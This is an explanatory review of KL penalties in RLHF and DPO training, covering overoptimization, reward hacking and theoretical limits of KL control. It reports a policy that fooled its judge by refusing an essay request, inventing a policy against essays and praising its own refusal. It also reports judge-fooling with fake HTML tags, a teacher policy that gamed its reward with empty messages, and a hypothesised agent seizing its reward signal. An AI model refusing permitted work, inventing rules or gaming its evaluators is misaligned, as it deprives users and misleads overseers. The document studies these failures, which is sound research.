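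They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass over 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries, and the models' win rate served as the true reward.

For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Surprisingly, most of the loosely constrained runs (those with a small β) did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse, so even a single pass was too long. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO kept KL lower than the other two losses, and its win rate showed little or no decline with the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

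The RL formula d(a − b·log d) fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The data support a win rate that rises and then falls as d grows, but they don't favor the logarithmic formula over the quadratic in d.

Newer models show the pattern too. Rafailov and colleagues found it in Gemma 2 2B on a different dataset of dialogues. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with DPO on the Reddit summaries, fell well below a 50% win rate against its reference model by the second epoch. That run failed even the quality standard, although the loss included the reference model throughout.

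Part of the reason is that the DPO loss doesn't determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the dataset. Suppose a dataset has two responses to a prompt, each of which wins once against the other, and the reference gives them equal probability. The loss is then at its lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. This is true of a policy that gives each response 50%, but also of one that gives each 0.5% and puts the other 99% on a third response that no labeler has judged.

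In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain why the DPO loss becomes less effective at keeping the policy near its reference as the policy moves away. Near the reference, the loss is approximately a term that widens the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, plus a squared term that limits that difference. If the responses come from the current policy, the squared term's gradient is proportional to that of the KL divergence, so it keeps the policy close to the reference. But offline pairs come from an older model, and the two gradients increasingly differ as the policy moves away. In a four-response example with a small β, they could even point in opposite directions, in which case the squared term pushes the policy further from the reference.

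The training loss doesn't show when quality is falling, either. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, win rate had little or no relationship to loss or to accuracy at predicting the labels. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) likewise consider validation loss an unreliable signal for when to stop training.

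*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compares two DPO runs on Qwen3-4B, at β = 0.1 and β = 0.05, with the learning rate adjusted to match. From the first epoch on, their validation losses differed by at most 0.005, but the run with the smaller β had about three to four times the KL. The DPO formula predicts roughly this, since halving β doubles the log-ratios and, for small shifts, KL grows with their square. Because runs with nearly equal losses can differ this much in KL, a developer has to sample from the policy and measure the KL directly to find out how far a DPO run has drifted.

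## Do runs with the penalty end better than runs without it?

Runs with the penalty sometimes end better than runs without it. In tests from 2026, the penalty mostly helped when the reward came from a learned reward model or a small AI judge, and it did little or did harm when the reward came from fixed rules. However, one large study of AI judges found no benefit from it. These tests compared the quality of finished models, which is a more practical comparison than the one in the sweep by Gao and colleagues, which compared runs at equal divergence. The test results differ partly because they come from different checkpoints and partly because "the KL penalty" can refer to quite different implementations.

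### AI judges that the penalty did not protect

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted the gold-model design to AI judges. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores, then used those judges to provide the reward for GRPO on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The runs lasted up to 1,200 steps.

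With judges that scored responses without reasoning first, every policy ended in severe reward hacking. Most policies got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold score fell. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, but it fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. That judge agreed closely with the gold judge on existing responses, at 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Rubrics written for each prompt raised its agreement to 89.7 but didn't prevent the hacking.

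Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty by default because they saw no gain from it. When they tested it separately with the non-reasoning judges, it did not prevent reward hacking. This is good evidence that a penalty can fail to protect a long training run, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit, such as delaying the decline.

When judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score rose throughout training, even at β = 0. But the best-scoring Llama policy had learned to fool the gold judge too. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits, it refused, invented a platform policy that forbade essays, and praised its own refusal. All 100 responses that the researchers inspected used this strategy. On a different benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The policy was useless despite its very high gold scores, so a high gold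 score doesn't guarantee that a run ended well. The penalty test didn't include reasoning judges, so it's unclear whether a penalty would have stopped the policy from learning this strategy.

### Where the penalty helped

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared training Qwen2.5 models with and without the penalty, using three kinds of reward.

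The first task was AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The researchers trained the reward model on comparisons made by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, which also graded the results against reference responses. They tuned β for each model size and used early stopping for every method. The second task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where the reward came either from rules or from a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge that was given the correct answer. The GSM8K figures are the share of test problems the trained model solved. The last column shows gradient regularization (GR), the paper's own alternative to the penalty.

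| Task and reward | Model size | Before RL | β = 0 | KL penalty | GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
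| GSM8K, rules | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rules | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The AlpacaFarm rows conflict most directly with Gao and colleagues, who found that stopping an unpenalized run early worked as well as a penalty. The unpenalized AlpacaFarm runs also stopped early, but they still ended 4 to 9 points below the penalized ones. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline three times, from supervised fine-tuning onward, the penalized win rates were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, a spread more than twice the gap between 21.7% and 27.6%.

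The 1.5B run with an AI judge is the clearest failure at β = 0. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, which fails even the quality standard. Unpenalized policies had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The penalty prevented the collapse but did not make up for the weak judge, since the same model reached 72.9% without a penalty when rules replaced the judge. The 1.5B result comes from a single run. At 0.5B, each method had three runs, and the averages of 20.7% and 24.2% are too close to separate, given standard deviations of 3.8 and 1.7 points.

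With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the 0.5B model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference at 1.5B. But the researchers did not tune β for GSM8K. They reused the value from their preference experiments, 0.05, which is 50 times the coefficient DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. A weaker penalty might have lowered the score less.

The rules also left some room for reward hacking. A correct answer earned up to 2 points and correct formatting up to 3, and the unpenalized 0.5B model over-optimized for formatting. On MATH, a harder problem set, a 1.5B model trained without any regularization kept improving on easy categories but began to get worse on hard ones. In categories where the starting model solved less than 20% of problems, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. The model was still better than at the start, so this run comfortably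 passed the quality standard.

### Gradient regularization

GR beat both the penalty and β = 0 in every row of the table. It places no limit on distance from the reference. Instead, it penalizes the steepness of the reward:

expected proxy reward − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to the model's parameters, ‖∇J‖ is its length, and γ sets the strength.

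Ackermann and colleagues approximate the gradient of this penalty because computing it exactly would take a lot of computation. The code computes the usual gradient, takes a trial step, scaled by a small number ε, in the direction that lowers the reward, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients, divided by ε, indicates how the steepness is changing. The code adds γ times this quantity to the original gradient, returns to the original parameters and updates them. In the math runs γ and ε were both 0.001, so apart from clipping, the sum was the second gradient, which was computed on a slightly worse version of the model.

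The theoretical argument connects flatness to the accuracy of the reward model in three steps:

- Penalizing steepness favors flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely change the reward.
- At a flat maximum, similar responses rarely receive very different proxy rewards.
- If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a sudden jump in the proxy reward must be an error.

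A formula puts a lower limit on the cost of such errors. Call two responses neighbors if they are within a distance δ of each other. Suppose the true rewards of neighbors never differ by more than m, and a share P of the pairs that the policy samples are neighbors whose proxy rewards differ by more than K. If K is larger than m, these errors add at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(m))² · P

to the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own responses. With m = 0.5, K = 3 and P = 0.1, that is about 0.022. Random guessing gives a total loss of 0.693, so the guaranteed increase is small.

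The proof needs strong assumptions. Responses must be continuous and normally distributed, the proxy reward must be smooth, and there must be a measure of distance under which the true reward never changes abruptly. These assumptions fit language poorly, since changing one digit can turn a correct solution into a wrong one. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but acknowledge that the assumption about the true reward is still disputable for reasoning tasks.

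The argument also applies only to sharp errors. If the proxy is wrong across a broad, flat region, GR could steer a policy into it, and a low gradient norm would then be falsely reassuring. A reward model that gives steadily more credit for length might have this kind of error. The researchers did not see such a failure in their experiments.

The experiments support the main idea better than the proof does. On Reddit summaries, the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell as the gradient norm fell. Strong gradient regularization reduced that loss below its initial level, which neither the KL penalty nor reference resets did. In the unregularized runs with an AI judge, the gradient norm rose as reward hacking began.

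This suggests why GR could beat the penalty, which discourages every departure from the reference, good or bad. GR lets the policy move far from the reference as long as it avoids sharp peaks. Its advantage over a tuned penalty was modest in the repeated 1.5B AlpacaFarm experiment, at 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. GR also worked best with a higher learning rate than the other methods, so faster learning may account for part of the gain.

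### Same target, different result

Ackermann and colleagues reached flat regions in another way, by resetting the reference during training. On Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B trained with a fixed reference and a tuned β won 62.2% of comparisons with the dataset's summaries, and resetting the reference every 200 steps raised this to 78.1%. Resets added 8 points for Pythia 2.8B and 16 for Qwen2.5 0.5B, but nothing for Qwen2.5 1.5B. On AlpacaFarm, resets did not clearly improve on a fixed reference, with win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% from the smallest model to the largest.

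The summary results are surprising because, in theory, five rounds at β = 0.3 with resets have the same optimal policy as one run at β = 0.06. In practice, the two runs reached similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score. The researchers also tried lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference, which has the same sequence of optimal policies as the resets. This worked better than a constant β, but not as well as resets.

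Their explanation is that the gradient norm falls mainly after the reward has leveled off, so continuing to train before each reset moves the policy to a flatter region, where the reward model is more accurate. Whatever the cause, two runs with the same theoretical target produced models of different quality, so we cannot use the formula for the best penalized policy to determine which method produces the better model.

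### The SignCert-PO sweep

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence for a nonzero penalty. It shares three authors with the GR paper, so the two are not fully independent.

SignCert-PO keeps the penalty and adds a reliability weight for each response. Algorithms like GRPO make a response more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. Reward model errors are therefore most damaging when they put a response on the wrong side of the average. SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move a response to the other side. It gives less weight to responses that a small change would move.

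The baseline was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that the GR paper also used. For two of the models, Ono and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and kept the one with the highest gold win rate. They kept 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, so removing the penalty (β = 0) did no better for either model. Stronger penalties kept the policy closer to the reference but left it less room to improve.

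Pythia 1B overoptimized even with the selected penalty. Its win rate peaked at 55.8% during training but ended at 21.0%, not far above the SFT model's 15.7%. With SignCert-PO at the same β, the win rate peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. The two methods differ by 39 points at the end of training but by only about 6 points at their best checkpoints.

A better-tuned penalty might have done much better. Ackermann and colleagues got their 62.2% with a fixed reference on the same model, dataset and gold reward model. They searched β values from 0.03 to 0.08, while the other search tried nothing between 0.01 and 0.1. They also used 278,000 preference pairs instead of 116,000, and other settings differed, so β may not fully explain the difference in results.

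The quality of the reward model matters at least as much. When Ono and colleagues retrained it on the current policy's responses every 100,000 samples, the Dr. GRPO baseline finished at 57.6% instead of 21.0%, though in a single run.

### One penalty, six gradients

All these comparisons assume that the penalty works as defined. Whether it does depends on how the code estimates the KL divergence and where it puts the estimate.

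Let u be log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] for a response y that the policy has sampled. Three estimators are common:

k1 = u

k2 = u²/2

k3 = u − 1 + exp(−u)

The averages of k1 and k3 both equal the KL divergence exactly, and k3 has the advantage of never being negative. The average of k2 approximates the divergence when the policy is close to the reference. However, a good estimate of the divergence may not give a good gradient.

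Some implementations subtract the KL estimate from the reward as a fixed number, so the RL algorithm favors responses with low estimates. Others put the estimate in the loss and differentiate it, which changes each sampled response's probability in whichever direction lowers the estimate.

In the two-response example from the first section, the reference gives A and B half the time each, and the policy gives A 90% of the time. A correct penalty should make B more likely again. The table shows the penalty's average gradient with respect to the gap between the logits of A and B. A positive gradient moves the policy back toward the reference, and the correct value is 0.198.

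| Estimator | Average estimate (true KL 0.368) | Gradient when in the reward | Gradient when in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.285 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k3 | 0.368 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

Of the six combinations, only k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are correct. Putting k3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. The k3 estimate is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B, so the code penalizes B, which the policy already gives too rarely. With k1, the estimate for B is −1.61, which becomes a bonus when the code subtracts it.

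Putting k3 in the loss, as GRPO does, gives the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite order, from the reference to the policy. In the example, this pull is twice as strong as it should be. But as the first section explained, it is far too weak against a response that the policy gives much more often than the reference does. The pull is strong for responses that the policy has almost stopped giving. The policy rarely samples these, so the strong pull comes in occasional large updates.

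*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* proves that using the k1 estimator in the reward is equivalent to using k2 in the loss when samples come from the current policy. It treats k3 in the loss as an approximation that holds only when the policy is close to the reference. It also points out that when training takes several steps on one batch, the policy changes, so the loss versions need a correction that common implementations omit.

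*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested the choices by training Qwen and Llama models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With fresh samples, combinations that gave biased gradients could make training unstable. Models trained with unbiased gradients performed better, both on tasks similar to the training tasks and on different ones.

### Why the results disagree

In the GR paper, the penalty helped with learned rewards but not with rule-based ones. The reward source explains much of this pattern, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also used learned judges and saw no benefit from the penalty.

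**Checkpoint selection** strongly affects this comparison. A penalty that only slows a run down will look excellent if the runs are compared after the faster one has collapsed, but useless if both continue until they collapse. In the GSM8K runs with an AI judge, true accuracy peaked early at β = 0, so the 1.9% is the result of letting the run continue past its peak. Liu and colleagues' finding that the penalty didn't prevent hacking also comes from long runs. Only the AlpacaFarm comparison used early stopping for both runs, and the run with the penalty still did better.

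One study used models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the other used models with 4 to 8 billion. But on AlpacaFarm the penalty's benefit grew with model size, from 4.1 points to 5.9 and then 8.6, so there is no reason here to expect it to disappear in larger models.

The estimator is a weak explanation for the disagreement, because both studies put the penalty in the loss. Ackermann and colleagues used k3, the standard estimate for GRPO in the open-source training library TRL. Putting the penalty in the loss may have made it look worse than it should in both studies, since k3 there only weakly discourages responses that the reference model would almost never give. Neither study tested k1 in the reward.

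**Tuning** is harder to dismiss, because the same β can have very different effects in the two setups. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues used, divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group, but Dr. GRPO doesn't. If a policy has nearly maximized its judge's score, and the scores of the responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of only 0.05, typical advantages are about 0.05 under Dr. GRPO but about 1 under GRPO. The reward therefore counts for 20 times as much against the same penalty under GRPO. This weakens the penalty's relative effect just when the policy is close to maximizing a flawed judge's score. That could explain why the penalty failed in one study and helped in the other, but nobody has tested it by running both algorithms against the same judge.

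## Can a policy go badly wrong at small KL?

Yes, a policy can stay within 0.01 nats of its reference and still give a disastrous output hundreds of thousands of times more often than the reference does. If the reward has certain kinds of error, the policy can also earn unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL. The experiments described so far show what training tends to do, and the theorems below show that a limit on KL rules out less than one might hope.

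### What a KL limit guarantees

Suppose the reference policy gives some bad output with probability q, and the new policy's KL divergence from it is at most K nats. Then the new probability p is at most

(K + log 2) / log(1/q)

*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) proves this bound in bits, where the log 2 becomes 1. The proof sorts outputs into two groups, bad outputs and all others, which cannot raise the KL. The KL between the two-group distributions is at least p · log(1/q) minus the entropy of a two-way split, which is at most log 2. Rearranging gives the bound.

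The table applies it to an output that the reference policy produces once in a billion samples. The last column is the exact maximum, found by solving the two-group equation numerically.

| KL limit | Bound on the new probability | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 3.4% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 52% | 52% |

Even by the exact figures, keeping the output's probability below one in a million would take a KL limit as low as about 0.000006 nats. The figures also apply to a single prompt, whereas training code usually reports an average over prompts. An average of 1 nat can mean 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest.

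The limit is much stronger for outputs that the reference almost never produces. If the reference probability q is e^−1000, which is plausible for a particular 100-token string of gibberish, a KL of 10 nats allows the policy to produce that string with a probability of at most about 1%. A KL limit is therefore better at preventing gibberish than at preventing harmful, fluent text that is only rare under the reference.

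KL control does not make the reward more accurate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" because training still maximizes the same flawed proxy, only over a smaller set of policies.

### Heavy-tailed errors

How much a policy can exploit a flawed proxy at small KL depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They call a quantity heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t, under the reference policy, shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

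For a concrete case, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. This is a Pareto distribution with a mean of 2, and errors above t average 2t. Now let the policy give responses with errors above t more often, with probability 10/t, and otherwise leave the reference's proportions alone. At t = 10,000:

- The probability of such an error rises from one in 100 million to one in a thousand.
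- The average error rises by about 0.001 × 20,000, or 20.
- The KL is 0.001 × ln(100,000) + 0.999 × ln(0.999), or about 0.01 nats.

At t = 1,000,000 the gain is still 20, but the KL falls to 0.00015 nats. Replacing 10/t with 1,000/t raises the gain to 2,000, and the KL still shrinks toward zero as t grows. No value of β prevents this, because expected reward minus β times the KL has no maximum. The formula for the best penalized policy is also undefined, because its normalizing sum Z is infinite.

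The average true reward hardly changes, because the policy behaves exactly like the reference 99.9% of the time and nothing makes the remaining 0.1% of responses any good. Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference's level as the KL goes to zero. If the true reward isn't light-tailed, those few responses could be bad enough to lower the average substantially. The change would also be hard to notice, because someone who read 100 responses from the policy at t = 10,000 would have a 90% chance of seeing none of the altered ones.

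Normally distributed errors behave very differently. If their standard deviation is 1, raising the average error by m requires a KL divergence of at least m²/2 nats, which is achieved by shifting the whole distribution. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats can therefore raise the average error by at most 0.14, and raising it by 20 requires 200 nats.

### Light-tailed errors, and why independence matters

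When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty helps. The best penalized policy multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β), which splits into one part for the error and one for the true reward. Because the two are independent, the policy selects for true reward just as it would if there were no error. If both are normal with variance 1, the average true reward rises by 1/β (10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01), and the KL divergence is 1/β² nats. Kwa and colleagues state the general result that if the true reward has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches 0.

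Together, the two theorems show that the KL penalty fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed and is unnecessary when they are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularization can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked with flawed rewards.

Kwa and colleagues find a similar split without using KL, under slightly stronger assumptions, when they keep only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They found that when errors are normal, a proxy loses its correlation with the goal extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. When errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative. Their rule of thumb for the power-law case is to select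 no fewer than the top 14% of candidates, even if the proxy correlates 0.99 with the goal.

Real errors, however, are rarely independent of quality. A reward model that overrates polish, for example, makes its largest mistakes on particular kinds of responses. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption. If the goal and the error are jointly normal, with any correlation, and the goal varies more, then raising the proxy still raises the goal without limit. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and optimizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. Oddly, the goal reaches that minimum faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the tail alone doesn't determine how bad the outcome is.

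Light-tailed error isn't sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues describe a true reward that is normal with variance 1, and a proxy that matches it except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where the proxy adds normal noise with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and has mean zero at every value of the true reward, but the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive noise. Kwa and colleagues say the average true reward approaches 0 as selection on the proxy increases. The limit is actually 1, because responses with true reward just below 1 need the least noise to reach a high proxy score, but they are right that more selection eventually stops helping.

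They suspect that this general kind of dependence explains the rise and fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. The alternative is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

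Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the paper also searched for high-scoring token sequences using a method designed to attack language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in reward. Simply selecting high-scoring responses from Llama's own samples would gain far more reward at the same KL.

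This is decent evidence that the exploit in the theorem was not available against those two models, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. The tests measured rewards rather than errors, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues expect heavy tails to be more likely in future sources of reward, since they are common in real-world quantities such as financial returns.

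Bounded rewards rule out the extreme case. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, as with a pass-or-fail check, a policy within K nats of the reference can raise its average reward by at most √(K/2), which is 0.07 at 0.01 nats. If true quality is also on a scale from 0 to 1, its average can fall by at most the same amount. However, this limit is already 0.71 at 1 nat, and at 2 nats it reaches 1, the full range of the scale, so it is no help beyond that. Bounding a reward can also distort it. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

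The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty the reward and the KL are more likely to both grow, which leaves room for true reward to grow too. They worry more about a fixed KL cap, or a controller that steers the KL toward a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' did. In their toy model, the policy can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme each hack is. Once the KL reaches the cap, the policy can still raise the proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme. This uses more KL, which the policy can offset by lowering the quality of its normal responses, with little loss of reward. They offer this as a guess about training.

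In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed. They raised the size of each score from a small reward model to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which exaggerates the extremes but preserves the ranking of responses. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on these scores with GRPO. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With Rényi penalties, it usually rose and leveled off.

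Rényi divergences penalize large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. The order-2 divergence, which is closely related to the χ² penalty, is the log of the average policy-to-reference probability ratio under the policy. In the Pareto example, the shift with a KL of 0.01 nats has an order-2 divergence of 4.6, which stays the same however large t gets. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 for every order in their experiment, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the runs that stayed stable also had a stronger penalty. Their guarantee covers only tails that shrink faster than any power law, which excludes the Pareto example. They describe the experiment as a stress test and say that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. Theory for the ordinary KL penalty has a similar gap. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function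 Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### When the reference only imitates someone trustworthy

The discussion so far has treated the reference policy as the standard of good behavior. But the reference policy is a language model that predicts what people would write, and developers trust those people more than the model's predictions. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether a policy that stays close to the reference policy also stays close to the people the reference policy imitates.

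A small KL from a policy to the imitator doesn't guarantee a small KL from the policy to the people being imitated, because KL divergences don't add up like distances. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The KL from the people to the imitator, which is what training the imitator minimizes, is only 0.001 nats. If a policy is identical to the imitator, the KL from the policy to the imitator is zero, but the KL from the policy to the people is infinite.

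Their main theorem shows that the gap can be large exactly where it matters. The imitator in the theorem is an ideal Bayesian predictor. It considers every computer program that could be producing the demonstrator's actions, gives each a prior weight of 2^(−length in bits), and updates on what the demonstrator does. (Here Bayes' rule produces the reference policy itself, whereas in the reading of Korbak and colleagues the reference serves as the prior for later training.)

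For any program that has predicted the demonstrator well so far, there is a second program that behaves identically until some event E first happens, then maximizes the reward from then on. The second program is longer only by the instructions for recognizing E and maximizing the reward. If those take Δ bits, its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first program's. Since E has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions, so past data can't distinguish them. When E does happen, the imitator must therefore assign at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability to the reward-maximizing behavior. A policy that switches to that behavior has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

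Δ has four parts:

- the length of the shortest description of E
- the length of the shortest description of the reward function
- the length needed to specify a number that combines the target score with the probability of the history so far
- a constant for the code that searches for a good policy

The required KL is a total for the agent's whole remaining lifetime. If Δ were 100 bits, 69 nats would be enough for near-maximal reward from E onward, whether the agent took a thousand more actions or a billion. Until E occurs, the agent can imitate and use none of its KL budget. Cohen and colleagues assume that the designers' reward is imperfect and that near-maximal reward is a sign of disaster, for example because the agent has taken control of its own reward signal.

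More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, "a trillion steps have passed" is a very short description of something that has never happened before. They don't attribute the problem to KL in particular. If the limit were on total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event), the agent would raise the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even with a perfect copy of the trusted policy as the reference.

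### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. The trained policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Instead of using a penalty, the researchers designed the policy so that its total KL from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit, either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

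The policy with a 20-nat KL budget learned to send empty messages as the teacher. The student then replied with empty messages, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The policy used much of its KL budget early to start this pattern. After that, Mixtral also assigned high probability to empty messages, so continuing added little KL. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more empty exchanges into the length limit. The 10-nat policy's smaller budget allowed only some of this behavior. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the untrained model's conversations won 89% of the time against the 20-nat policy's and 85% of the time against the 10-nat policy's.

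Doubling the length of the conversations while keeping the same total KL budget left empty messages about as frequent at 10 nats and made them more frequent at 20. A low KL per token therefore doesn't show that a policy is safe when outputs are long, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track the total KL. They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policies were more than 10 nats from human behavior even though they stayed within 10 nats of the model.

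The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that a policy can incur KL divergence once to move a predictive model into a simple pattern that people rarely follow. It doesn't show an agent waiting for an unprecedented event, and the simplicity of silence doesn't come from maximizing reward, as the simplicity of the theorem's policy does. The experiment also covers one base model and a handful of runs, and the researchers discarded one run because the policy had learned too little.

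### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. If three models give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0%, the reference gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 100%. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

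If the set contains the true model of the demonstrator, this reference never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A policy's KL from the reference is then at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator, so a limit on KL from the reference also limits KL from the demonstrator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) introduced the imitator and proved that events unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, and that the imitator quickly comes to ask for help less often.

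Nobody knows how to compute it at scale. An ensemble of models might approximate the set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble could miss a hypothesis that matters. The method also restricts what the policy can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter said the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another argued that people can judge results, such as a cure for malaria, even when no person would have taken the steps that led to them. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow decent superhuman performance, but not the best possible.

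### How Bayesian are real models?

The theorem depends on an imitator that remains uncertain in new situations, and real networks may not. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate experts at simulated robot tasks, such as opening a door with a mechanical hand. In situations unlike those in the demonstrations, the networks became more certain of their predictions, although they had no basis for them. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that works much more like an ideal Bayesian, became less certain, as it should.

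An overconfident reference causes the opposite problem. It assigns almost all its probability to a narrow range of actions, so the KL penalty becomes very large and pulls the policy toward those actions, which may be poor. In Rudner and colleagues' experiments, this made training slow and unstable. In an unfamiliar situation, the KL penalty can therefore constrain the policy too little if the reference resembles Cohen and colleagues' imitator, or too much if it is overconfident like the references in Rudner and colleagues' experiments.

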